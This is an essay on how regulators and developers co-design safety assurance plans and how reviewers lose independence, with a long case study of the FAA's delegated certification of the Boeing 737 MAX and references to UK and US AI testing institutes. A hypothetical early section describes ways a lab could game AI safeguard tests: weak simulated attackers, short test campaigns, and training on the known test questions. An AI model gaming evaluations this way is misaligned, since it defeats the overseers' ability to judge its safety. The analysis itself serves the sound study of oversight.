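# Reviewer independence when regulators and developers design safety assurance together

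## What it means to co-design an assurance plan, and what counts as capture

Safety assurance is the work of showing that a product is safe enough for its intended use before it goes into use. In aviation, medicine and, more recently, artificial intelligence, a developer builds the product and produces the evidence, and a reviewer, often a regulator or a government testing body, judges whether the evidence is good enough. The developer may present the evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Before the evidence exists, there is usually an assurance plan, an agreed list of the hazards, tests, pass marks and arguments that the developer will use to show that the product is safe enough.

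A reviewer and a developer co-design an assurance plan when they write or agree it together before the evidence exists. A reviewer who instead waits for the finished product may find that the developer ran the wrong tests and that the evidence is useless. Helping to plan the evidence avoids this, but the reviewer may later be unable to reject a product that passed a list of tests they had approved. The best-known troubled case is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice after the US regulator had left most of the certification work to Boeing. Government institutes that test AI models now face the same choice about when to get involved.

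### Six steps in the life of a plan

In a hypothetical case, a lab wants to release an AI model and must show that its safeguards stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. The parties start by listing hazards. A hazard left off the list gets no test, pass mark or safety argument, so a developer can gain a great deal from an omission, and nobody is likely to notice it later. The lab might, in good faith, list a novice who asks outright for attack code but leave out a skilled attacker who splits the request into twenty harmless-looking questions.

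Small concessions on the pass mark can have a large effect. Suppose the safeguards' true failure rate is 1%, which the reviewer would consider too high, and the plan calls for 100 attempts. If the plan allows no failures, the lab still passes with probability $0.99^{100}$, about 37%. If the reviewer agrees to allow one failure, the probability roughly doubles to $0.99^{100} + 100 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{99}$, about 74%.

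The choice of tests also affects the chance of passing. With 300 attempts and no failures allowed, these safeguards would pass only about 5% of the time, so the lab benefits from a shorter test campaign, which it can justify on grounds of cost. (This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which isn't true of real attacks.) The lab benefits at least as much if the testers simulate weak attackers, or if it learns the exact questions early enough to train the model on them.

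Someone then has to interpret the results. If the model declines to write the attack but explains which of three weaknesses would be easiest to exploit, for example, the grader has to decide whether that counts as a failure. If the lab wrote the grading guide or supplied the expert grader, it has a say in every borderline decision.

Test campaigns also depart from their plans. A server may crash halfway through, or the lab may update the model a week after testing. If the lab can call one failed run invalid and repeat it, the 37% chance of passing rises to 60%. If everyone agrees that results from the old version count for the new one, the lab doesn't have to repeat the campaign.

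Finally, someone signs a statement that the evidence is sufficient. The developer gains if the signer is a sympathetic official, if the launch date is already public, or if signing now only means confirming that every item on the list is ticked.

Strictly speaking, co-design covers only the hazards, pass marks and tests, because only these are decided before the evidence is gathered. A reviewer can work with the developer on all three and still decide alone how to interpret the results, how to handle deviations from the plan and whether to sign off.

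### Agreeing on a method without agreeing on a conclusion

Two parties agree on a method when they settle what to measure, and how, before anyone knows the results. They agree on a conclusion when the reviewer accepts in advance that certain results will mean approval. A pass mark such as "no failures in 300 attempts" can be part of either agreement. If it is only a necessary condition for release, the lab does not release when the safeguards fail, and the reviewer can still refuse approval if they pass. If it is also a sufficient condition, the reviewer has decided the case early, including for hazards that nobody had thought of yet. The parties can easily move from the first kind of agreement to the second without meaning to.

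Developers can fairly object that they spend money in reliance on the plan, and they may see little reason to agree to one if passing guarantees nothing. A workable compromise is for the reviewer to stand by the plan unless it can point to a specific problem, such as a hazard missing from the list, a test that didn't measure what both sides thought it measured, or a product that changed after testing. Agreeing on methods early and in writing can also strengthen the reviewer's position, because the developer can no longer argue for a more lenient pass mark after seeing the results.

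### Why reviewers and developers plan together

The case for early joint work is strong. A developer who learns in month three that the reviewer wants a different test can change course with less rework and delay than if the product were already finished. Faults found early are also easier to fix, and the developer's engineers usually know the product better than anyone in government.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) make this last point for the most capable AI systems in *From Principles to Rules*. They recommend that governments start with high-level principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and urgently build up regulators' own capacity. They explicitly assume that risks are poorly understood and change fast, that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that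 regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. These assumptions favour working together. But they also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, which would mean that developers, who know the product best, also have the most to gain from a lenient plan.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. This is some evidence for early access to models, but weaker evidence for joint authorship of the assurance plan, since an outsider with the same access might have found the same faults.

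### The government testing institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as a research organisation inside government. It tests leading models before and after release, and has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that AISI is not a regulator and counted ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain models or to restrict or halt their deployment. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it regulated alone.

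Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2026 the government renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Like AISI, it started without regulatory powers, and its work with companies has rested on voluntary commitments. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) treated the lack of regulatory powers as one of the traits that define such bodies. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give the center a basis in law, Roll Call reported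 in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### What counts as capture

When a reviewer approves something that turns out badly, critics often call the reviewer captured. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and the regulation operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that suppress substitutes or promote complementary products, and fixed prices. One test in the article used the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks, so Stigler expected tighter limits where rail hauls were short, and looser ones where farmers owned many trucks or the roads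 were good. The data fitted these predictions, and the three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, as Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. The article is also mostly about prices and competition, not about whether a safety test was hard enough. A more serious difficulty is the method, which works backwards from who gained to what the rule was for. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost any policy leaves somebody better off, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. In their definition, capture means that regulation is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent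 and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

1. Offer an account of the public interest that is specific enough to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Show that the industry meant this to happen and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

Their example of insufficient evidence is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, to a railroad president. Olney advised him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because such a body would come to share the railroads' views. The letter shows only that one interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that capture happened.

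*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of the book in the New Rambler Review, called this definition exceptionally demanding. Carpenter and Moss concede that it may miss real cases, but they think people far more often see capture where there is none. The underlying difficulty, according to Engstrom (2013), is that a claim of capture requires both a view of the public interest and a difficult judgement about a counterfactual. Carpenter has since suggested in ProMarket that one could infer the public interest from the statutes an agency serves. That may work for aviation, but Parliament has passed no such statute for AISI. The first of the Commons committee's ten gaps is also the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds, so someone who accused AISI of capture would struggle to say what standard it had abandoned.

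Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or completely replaced, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation without eliminating it. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. If that is right, evidence that developers have some influence over a reviewer is a reason to repair the arrangement, but not yet to end it.

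A bad approval can have quite different causes. In the example of the invented lab, criminals might get past the safeguards a month after the reviewer signed off.

- The reviewer may have had the right data and misread it. This is error, and over many cases one would expect errors to fall on the strict side as well as the lenient one.
- Perhaps nobody had time to open the test logs. Understaffing leaves traces such as backlogs and unread files, and money can cure it.
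- The lab may have hidden the failed runs. In that case the reviewer's judgement could have been sound on everything it saw, and the remedy is direct access to the raw results, with penalties for concealment.
- Or the reviewer saw the problem, understood it, and gave way because the lab pushed, as it had on earlier products. Only this history fits the definition of capture.

Real cases mix these. Deception works better on a reviewer who has no time to check. An industry may also lobby to keep its reviewer's budget small, in which case the understaffing results from capture.

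### Four kinds of independence

That list leaves out one case. A reviewer may give way even though nobody pressured it, because it had come to see the product as the developer does. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, so it excludes this case, but this is probably the most natural worry about co-design. The broader notion of independence does cover it. Independence is the ability to reach and state an unwelcome conclusion, and a reviewer can lose it in at least four ways.

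Financial independence depends on who pays the reviewer. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), complains that safety claims about AI still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors the companies picked. AISI and CAISI are more financially independent because taxpayers fund them.

Organisational independence depends on who can overrule, reassign or silence the reviewer. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the US center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the center's findings in deference to the industry, while others expect the change to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The center had already stopped publishing its research. Whatever the reason, a reviewer that does not publish can still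 reach an unwelcome conclusion but has lost part of its ability to state it.

Informational independence means being able to find things out without the developer's permission, and AISI is weak on this despite its budget. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount a September 2026 Politico report that the White House had asked the leading labs to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a Tony Blair Institute paper, argues that AISI should stay out of regulation because becoming a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. Labs may be more guarded with a body that can punish them. But relying on their goodwill also makes a reviewer dependent, and Parliament could give an institute a right to see models without also giving it the job of licensing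 them.

Independence of mind is the hardest kind of independence to observe from outside. A reviewer may have public money, a protected budget and full access to the model, and still struggle to believe that it helped choose the wrong tests.

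## How Boeing certified the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf

In US aircraft certification, the manufacturer's employees do most of the reviewing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every US-built airliner before it carries passengers, but its staff is limited and the manufacturers' engineers usually know the aircraft better. So for more than fifty years the FAA has authorised some of those engineers to make findings on its behalf. Aviation authorities in other countries do this too.

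### How delegation works

A federal statute allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified private individuals. Under the older system, the FAA appointed each of them itself. Some worked for the manufacturer and others were independent consultants, but each had a contact at the FAA who oversaw the work. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which took four years to phase in. Under an ODA, a company sets up a unit of its own employees to act for the FAA. A company with enough experience also chooses the unit's members, with little FAA involvement.

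The fullest account of how this worked at Boeing is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing appointed, paid and supervised about 1,500 unit members, then called "authorized representatives", so they lacked financial and organisational independence from the start.

When Boeing wants approval for a change to the flight controls, it proposes a certification plan, which sets out the rules that apply and how Boeing will show that the design meets them. This is an assurance plan under another name. An FAA engineer, or a unit member if the FAA delegates the job, must accept the plan. Boeing's engineers then produce the evidence, and either an FAA engineer or a unit member decides whether it shows compliance. The FAA is supposed to review the unit's work according to risk. It issues the certificate itself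 and remains responsible for the result.

The FAA meant to delegate the certification of designs that were low-risk, non-critical or well understood, so that its engineers could concentrate on safety-critical and novel ones. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91.

The final share, 87%, doesn't look unusual for the industry. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Which tasks the FAA delegated matters more. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), an international panel, examined this in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to its findings, as quoted by the House committee, the FAA first kept the safety-critical areas and then delegated them, including system safety documents for the Maneuvering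 Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command.

The FAA also let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the project's certification plans at the outset, and more later. This did not appear to be common practice to JATR's members, though they had not surveyed other manufacturers exhaustively. Those plans can hardly be called co-designed, because Boeing employees acted for both the developer and the regulator.

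### A small office with two jobs

The FAA oversaw all this from its Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office in Seattle. JATR counted 45 employees there, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The Department of Transportation OIG (2020), the inspector general's office for the FAA's parent department, counted 42 employees, including 23 engineers, and the House committee reports the same figures. On either count, there were more than sixty unit members for every FAA engineer. The office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's five airliner programmes, and some of these staff were new engineers with little experience of this work.

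These engineers certified the items that the FAA had kept and oversaw the unit that certified everything else. Certification probably tends to take time from oversight, because it comes with a deadline and a company waiting for the answer, while nobody is waiting for an audit. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions representing aviation safety staff complained that the office was "focused on meeting Boeing certification needs" and put few resources into oversight. The unions had a motive to say this, since they were fighting a reorganisation that they said would cut engineers' involvement in oversight by 60%. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general had already reported in 2015 that the FAA had no sound way to determine how many staff ODA oversight needed, and that its oversight often found paperwork errors and missed more serious risks. In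 2021 the inspector general's office found that engineers in the Boeing office were still struggling to balance the two jobs.

The staffing ratio mattered more because, under the ODA system, Boeing managers and advisers stood between unit members and the FAA's specialists. This was partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists had to answer. A unit member could contact the FAA office directly only to understand technical points about a method of compliance that the FAA had already documented. JATR concluded that these layers prevented the "free communication of issues/concerns to the FAA".

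### Pressure on unit members

In November 2016, when certification work on the MAX was at its height, Boeing surveyed its unit members. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee's staff describe the 39% inconsistently, in one place as people who had experienced undue pressure and in another as people who perceived "potential" undue pressure, which is a weaker claim. Even the weaker version is a bad result for people who were supposed to make decisions as the FAA would. The programme's general manager and chief engineer both told committee staff that they knew of the survey, but neither considered undue pressure a significant problem.

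At the end of 2015 Boeing settled a group of FAA enforcement cases for $12 million. The FAA insisted that the two most senior people in the ODA unit "will not advocate" for the company, which suggests that they had done so before. JATR's members saw signs of undue pressure, and the security news site HSToday reported that Boeing later paid $1.21 million to settle FAA cases alleging pressure on unit members.

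The FAA could dismiss a representative who did the job badly, but it rarely did, and the process was slow. In one case under the older system, the FAA refused to renew a representative's appointment more than three years after concerns about the person's work first arose. A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that under the older one "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" for failing to decide as the FAA would, and believed that this check was gone under the newer one.

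An internal presentation from June 2012 gives some idea of how Boeing saw its unit members. The rules at the time required a modern crew-alerting system, which ranks warnings for pilots when several things fail at once. Boeing wanted an exception for the MAX, arguing that the cost was out of proportion to the safety benefit, and the FAA later granted it. The slides called for help from finance staff on "how to structure our cost story", and for "buy-in" from the unit members. Boeing may only have been checking that the reviewers agreed, as any applicant would, but these reviewers were colleagues, and it was counting on their support before it put the case to the FAA.

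### MCAS before certification

The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing applied to amend the existing certificate, so reviewers had to assess only what had changed and what the changes affected. Boeing had a commercial reason to make the changes look small. It had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 of the aircraft on firm order and options on another 191, so that requirement could cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

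Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted in a different position, made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. The software used a reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Boeing first designed it for steep, tightening turns at high speed. Christopher Hart, who chaired JATR, described this early version as "relatively benign".

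In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. One pilot's slow reaction doesn't prove much, but it was a good reason to run more tests. Boeing engineers repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of the Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about it. The House committee's staff found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing said it had no obligation to share the documents, and the staff accepted that no rule required it to.

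In June 2013, Boeing employees discussed what to call MCAS. According to the minutes, emphasising that it was a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name internally but describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, a system that earlier 737s already had. A unit member agreed to this. Boeing therefore described MCAS to the FAA in terms chosen to avoid extra scrutiny, and the House staff have no evidence that the unit member told the FAA why. In a 2020 letter to the committee, a Boeing lawyer wrote that the meeting had simply agreed to keep using the name MCAS, and did not mention the decision to describe it differently to outsiders.

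In December 2015, a unit member asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures." The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but Boeing delivered it with MCAS relying on only one at a time.

In March 2016, the MAX programme's general manager and chief engineer approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed, so that the aircraft would meet an FAA requirement on behaviour near a stall. Within hours, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which handled pilot training, to ask for MCAS to be removed from the flight crew operations manual. The group agreed, but its staff did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House investigators could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with the request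 to the FAA.

Boeing did not repeat its analyses of single and multiple failures for the more powerful version. It acknowledged this to the FAA at a December 2018 briefing, after the first crash.

On a test flight in June 2016, MCAS kept activating and the pilot had trouble trimming the aircraft. A unit member raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, which later occurred together in both crashes. Boeing's test pilots in particular discounted these concerns. Boeing reviewed the matter, found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. Nobody told the FAA about the concerns.

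Two months later the FAA provisionally approved training on a computer, without a simulator, which it estimated pilots could complete in about two hours. It certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017.

The inspector general found in 2020 that FAA staff involved in flight testing knew about the redesign but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not, according to Courthouse News. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the modifications, including the large increase in MCAS's power to lower the nose. So neither Boeing nor their own colleagues had told the certification engineers about the redesign.

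Important information also failed to reach decision-makers inside Boeing. The chief engineer who approved the redesign told House investigators he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. His account is some evidence against the theory that Boeing's leaders understood the danger and hid it. It also makes the unit members' silence more important, because several of them knew things he did not.

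The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argues, citing JATR, that FAA engineers who knew the details of MCAS would probably have spotted that it could overpower the other flight controls. That seems plausible, though not certain, because a unit member asked the right questions in 2016 and colleagues explained them away. An FAA engineer would have heard the same reassurances from the same experienced test pilots, but would not have depended on Boeing for a salary.

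In August 2017, after the MAX was certified, Boeing found that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. A unit member agreed to a plan to delay the fix until 2020. Boeing told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash. The alert was not safety-critical, but it was part of the design the FAA had approved, so Boeing was delivering aircraft that did not match their certificate.

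### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor had triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought to raise it. The aircraft had suffered the same fault on its previous flight, when a third pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain of that flight did not mention this remedy in the maintenance log.

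In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA did not review MCAS in detail until January 2019, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. That was almost two years after it had certified the aircraft.

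On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. One sensor had again given false readings, and MCAS activated four times. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

### Specialists whom the FAA's managers overruled

The FAA's certification engineers mostly did not know enough about MCAS to object to it, but in two other cases they did object and their managers overruled them. These cases concerned the 737 MAX's rudder cables, which link the pilots' controls to the rudder, and lightning protection on Boeing's 787 Dreamliner. The House committee reports that in such cases FAA specialists had judged Boeing's designs potentially unsafe and in breach of FAA rules, and that managers sided with Boeing at its request.

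Two reversals don't prove much by themselves, because specialists can be wrong and settling technical disagreements is part of a manager's job, but many FAA employees thought they were part of a pattern. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, surveyed the FAA's aviation safety staff between October 2019 and February 2020. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56% of respondents believed that outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions, and 54% thought the FAA did not delegate certification work appropriately. Across the whole safety organisation, 49% believed that nobody would address safety concerns they reported.

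Only 1,814 of 7,147 employees responded, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to do so. Respondents also answered after two crashes and months of bad press. Still, 71% said their immediate manager supported safety, which suggests that they were not critical of everything. Their complaints were mostly about senior managers, who could overrule specialists.

### Three verdicts

Three sets of investigators examined this history and agreed on most of the facts. They disagreed more about what to call it.

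| Report | Who wrote it | Were the rules followed? | Main judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020 | The committee's Democratic majority staff, after an 18-month investigation | Some of the unit members' failures to inform the FAA broke no rule | "Grossly insufficient oversight" resulting from regulatory capture |
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019 | An independent chair and 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities | Yes, for the rule on changed aircraft, but the rule did not deal adequately with how changes interact | The FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's work on it independently |
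| Department of Transportation OIG, 2021 | The Transportation Department's inspector general | Yes, by both the FAA and Boeing | Weak guidance and processes led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, and the ODA did not ensure that unit members were independent enough |

The House staff worked for the committee's Democratic leaders, but they could draw on about 600,000 pages of records, two dozen interviews and numerous whistleblowers. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, set up JATR, though none of its FAA members had worked on certifying the MAX. JATR's members did not have to agree on recommendations. They left open whether the ODA system was desirable in general, but they wanted the FAA to be involved earlier and more directly in safety-critical work. The inspector general's 2020 timeline made no recommendations. The inspector general then made 14 in 2021, and the FAA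 accepted all of them.

The inspector general's finding means that Boeing and the FAA could follow the certification process while the engineers certifying the aircraft remained unaware of a major change to its flight controls. Hart made a related point in the letter that accompanied JATR's findings, arguing that as systems grow more complex, complying with every regulation does not necessarily make an aircraft safe. The committee's senior Republicans leaned toward treating compliance with the process as exoneration when they responded to the 2020 timeline. In a statement carried by AJOT, a transport trade journal, they said that the FAA had followed its certification process and that some of the assumptions behind its decisions now needed another look.

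Whether the FAA was captured depends partly on which decisions one looks at. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a policy shift away from the public interest is fairly easy to show here. The FAA's own policy was to keep safety-critical and novel work for itself, but it delegated the MCAS safety documents to Boeing.

The industry's intent, which their definition also requires, is harder to establish. The best evidence is the way delegation grew. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with industry on problems in its certification process. The FAA set up a committee co-chaired by Bahrami, then a more junior FAA manager, and a Boeing employee who worked on the company's ODA. On the committee's recommendations, the FAA drew up plans to improve and expand the ODA programme. So industry did help to shape the policy, but Congress had invited it to, and the FAA had a respectable case for delegating,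 since US airlines had suffered one passenger death in about a decade. The House staff reply that this record bred complacency, which may be true but is not the same as capture. The two cases in which FAA managers overruled their specialists fit the definition better, because the specialists had identified a problem and the managers gave way to the company.

Concealment and understaffing seem to explain more of the MCAS failure than "capture" does. FAA engineers did not yield to Boeing over the redesign, because Boeing never gave them the documents and their colleagues in flight testing did not tell them about it. The FAA still bears much of the responsibility, because it had chosen to rely on Boeing employees to tell it what it needed to know.

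## Whether early agreement caused the 737 MAX failure

People can draw two opposite lessons about early joint work from the 737 MAX. One is that the FAA was too close to Boeing, and that after years of joint planning FAA engineers could no longer see the aircraft as an outsider would. The other is that the FAA was too little involved, because it agreed how Boeing would show that the aircraft was safe and then lost track of what Boeing was building.

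### Too close or too absent

Boeing and FAA staff started early, holding their first familiarisation meetings in spring 2012 and settling which rules applied to the aircraft in February 2014, three years before certification. These dates come from the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). The transportation secretary appointed the committee's five aviation experts after the second crash to review the FAA's certification process, and they counted early engagement among the programme's strengths.

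JATR's findings suggest that some of the resulting agreements were poor. The FAA formally accepted Boeing's process for catching design errors, although the process fell short of industry best practice for interacting systems. JATR also heard that the authorities had agreed to leave Boeing's safety assessment of the whole aircraft out of the certification plan, but it found no record of this agreement apart from the plan itself.

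In another case, FAA staff raised a reasonable concern that many small changes might together require more pilot training than Boeing proposed. Boeing replied that its earlier projects offered no precedent for considering cumulative effects and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this answer in January 2016. Boeing had used past practice as an argument against asking something new, which is a danger of long cooperation.

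A December 2020 report by the Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee contains a more serious allegation. Whistleblowers told the staff that senior FAA managers had decided the level of MAX pilot training before anyone evaluated it. If true, this would be an agreement on a conclusion, not just on a method. But the staff could not substantiate the allegation, and two FAA employees who knew how the agency had set the training requirements said they were unaware of any pressure from management.

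The case that the FAA was not involved enough rests mainly on JATR's Recommendation 4, which calls for the FAA to take part early enough to know the design, all the assumptions behind it and every change to it. It also suggests "feedback paths", so that the FAA would reconsider safety and compliance as the design develops. On the MAX, Boeing submitted its hazard assessments only when the FAA was about to authorise certification flight tests, much too late to influence the design of MCAS. Even then, the FAA received only a summary, and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents.

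JATR also recommended that the FAA and manufacturers work out detailed safety assessment methods together early on, which amounts to co-design. Most of JATR's members came from aviation authorities, so they may have been inclined to favour more work by regulators. But they had examined the poor agreements closely and concluded that the FAA should get involved sooner.

Early involvement would not have been enough without the feedback, though. Until March 2016 the FAA would have been studying the milder, high-speed version of MCAS, and might have found it reassuring. According to the special committee, the FAA accepted the detailed certification plans in November 2016, eight months after Boeing approved the more powerful version. Yet JATR found that Boeing had not updated the plans to describe MCAS's new role at low speed, so they were apparently already out of date when the FAA accepted them.

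### The four-second pilot

Boeing and the FAA did share an important assumption from the start about how quickly pilots react. Under FAA guidance, test pilots checking how an aircraft behaves after a malfunction must wait before correcting it, often allowing one second to recognise the fault and three more to react. JATR found that manufacturers seemed to treat this test-flight instruction as a prediction that airline pilots would respond correctly within four seconds.

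MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so a false activation would move it $0.27 \times 4 = 1.08$ degrees if the pilot took four seconds to respond. Boeing assumed that a pilot could easily overcome this. A pilot who took eight seconds would face twice as much movement. The four-second figure was one reason the failure received the less severe rating of "major", according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

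JATR found no studies that supported the figure, and traced the three-second reaction time to guidance from 1968, when crews constantly monitored their autopilots. In FAA studies, non-airline pilots had taken many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. A NASA study of airline pilots also found much longer times than the guidance allowed, even for events that the pilots expected. A manufacturer had to justify its assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so it could assume one second without justification.

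Test pilots know which fault is coming and how to respond. The crews of the two aircraft that crashed faced several alerts at once, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) noted that FAA guidance did not clearly explain how to account for multiple alerts. The board's chairman said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed", as quoted in AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019).

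People may keep relying on an assumption after a design changes if nothing prompts them to review it. On the MAX, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor could trigger MCAS, a system the previous 737 did not have. This changed what pilots would have to deal with when a sensor failed. But JATR found that Boeing had carried over its assumptions about pilots' responses from earlier programmes without formally validating them.

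Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS covered Revision C of the software requirements, which had values only for high speeds. Boeing added values for low speeds in Revision D, during flight testing, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) team saw no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C.

Boeing regarded high speed as the critical case, so it saw no need to revise the assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds. It also concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to a trimmed state after each. That conclusion depended on the assumption about pilots that most needed checking. Boeing kept its assumptions in internal documents, separate from its database of requirements, so a change to the requirements did not automatically prompt a review of the assumptions.

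An agreement about what to tell pilots also became outdated. In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual on the grounds that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". In November he told a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in a simulator and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Two months later he reminded an FAA employee that they had agreed to delete MCAS from a draft report on pilot training, and gave the same reason. The Senate Commerce Committee describes all three messages. A jury acquitted the pilot of fraud in 2022. Whatever he intended, the FAA was keeping to an agreement based on a description that no longer matched the aircraft.

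Boeing also had evidence that the FAA lacked against the four-second figure. In Boeing's 2012 simulator test, the response took ten seconds. "The reaction time was long", one employee wrote to another that November, in an email quoted by Fortune (2020). CBS News reported that Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong.

### A simulator test after the crashes

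The FAA had a chance to test the assumption properly while it was working to return the MAX to service. Senate Commerce Committee staff describe a simulator test in which two FAA pilots responded to an MCAS failure. One was a certification test pilot, and the other came from the Aircraft Evaluation Group and took part only because a second test pilot was unavailable. According to a whistleblower, Boeing officials told them just beforehand to "remember, get right on that pickle switch", which adjusts the stabiliser. The test pilot reacted in about 4 seconds and the other pilot in about 16.

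An FAA employee confirmed the details and results to the Senate staff. When the staff asked another employee, whom they understood to be the slower pilot, a Transportation Department lawyer did not let that employee answer. The staff concluded that Boeing had improperly coached the pilots and that Boeing and FAA officials had set out to reaffirm the four-second assumption.

The evidence that the pilots were coached is fairly good, though it comes from a whistleblower and one corroborating interview. The evidence that the outcome was predetermined is weaker, since a 16-second reaction does not support the assumption that pilots react in four seconds. Two pilots are too few to show how long pilots usually take. But coaching should have made them faster, so the slow result is more worrying than it would have been without coaching.

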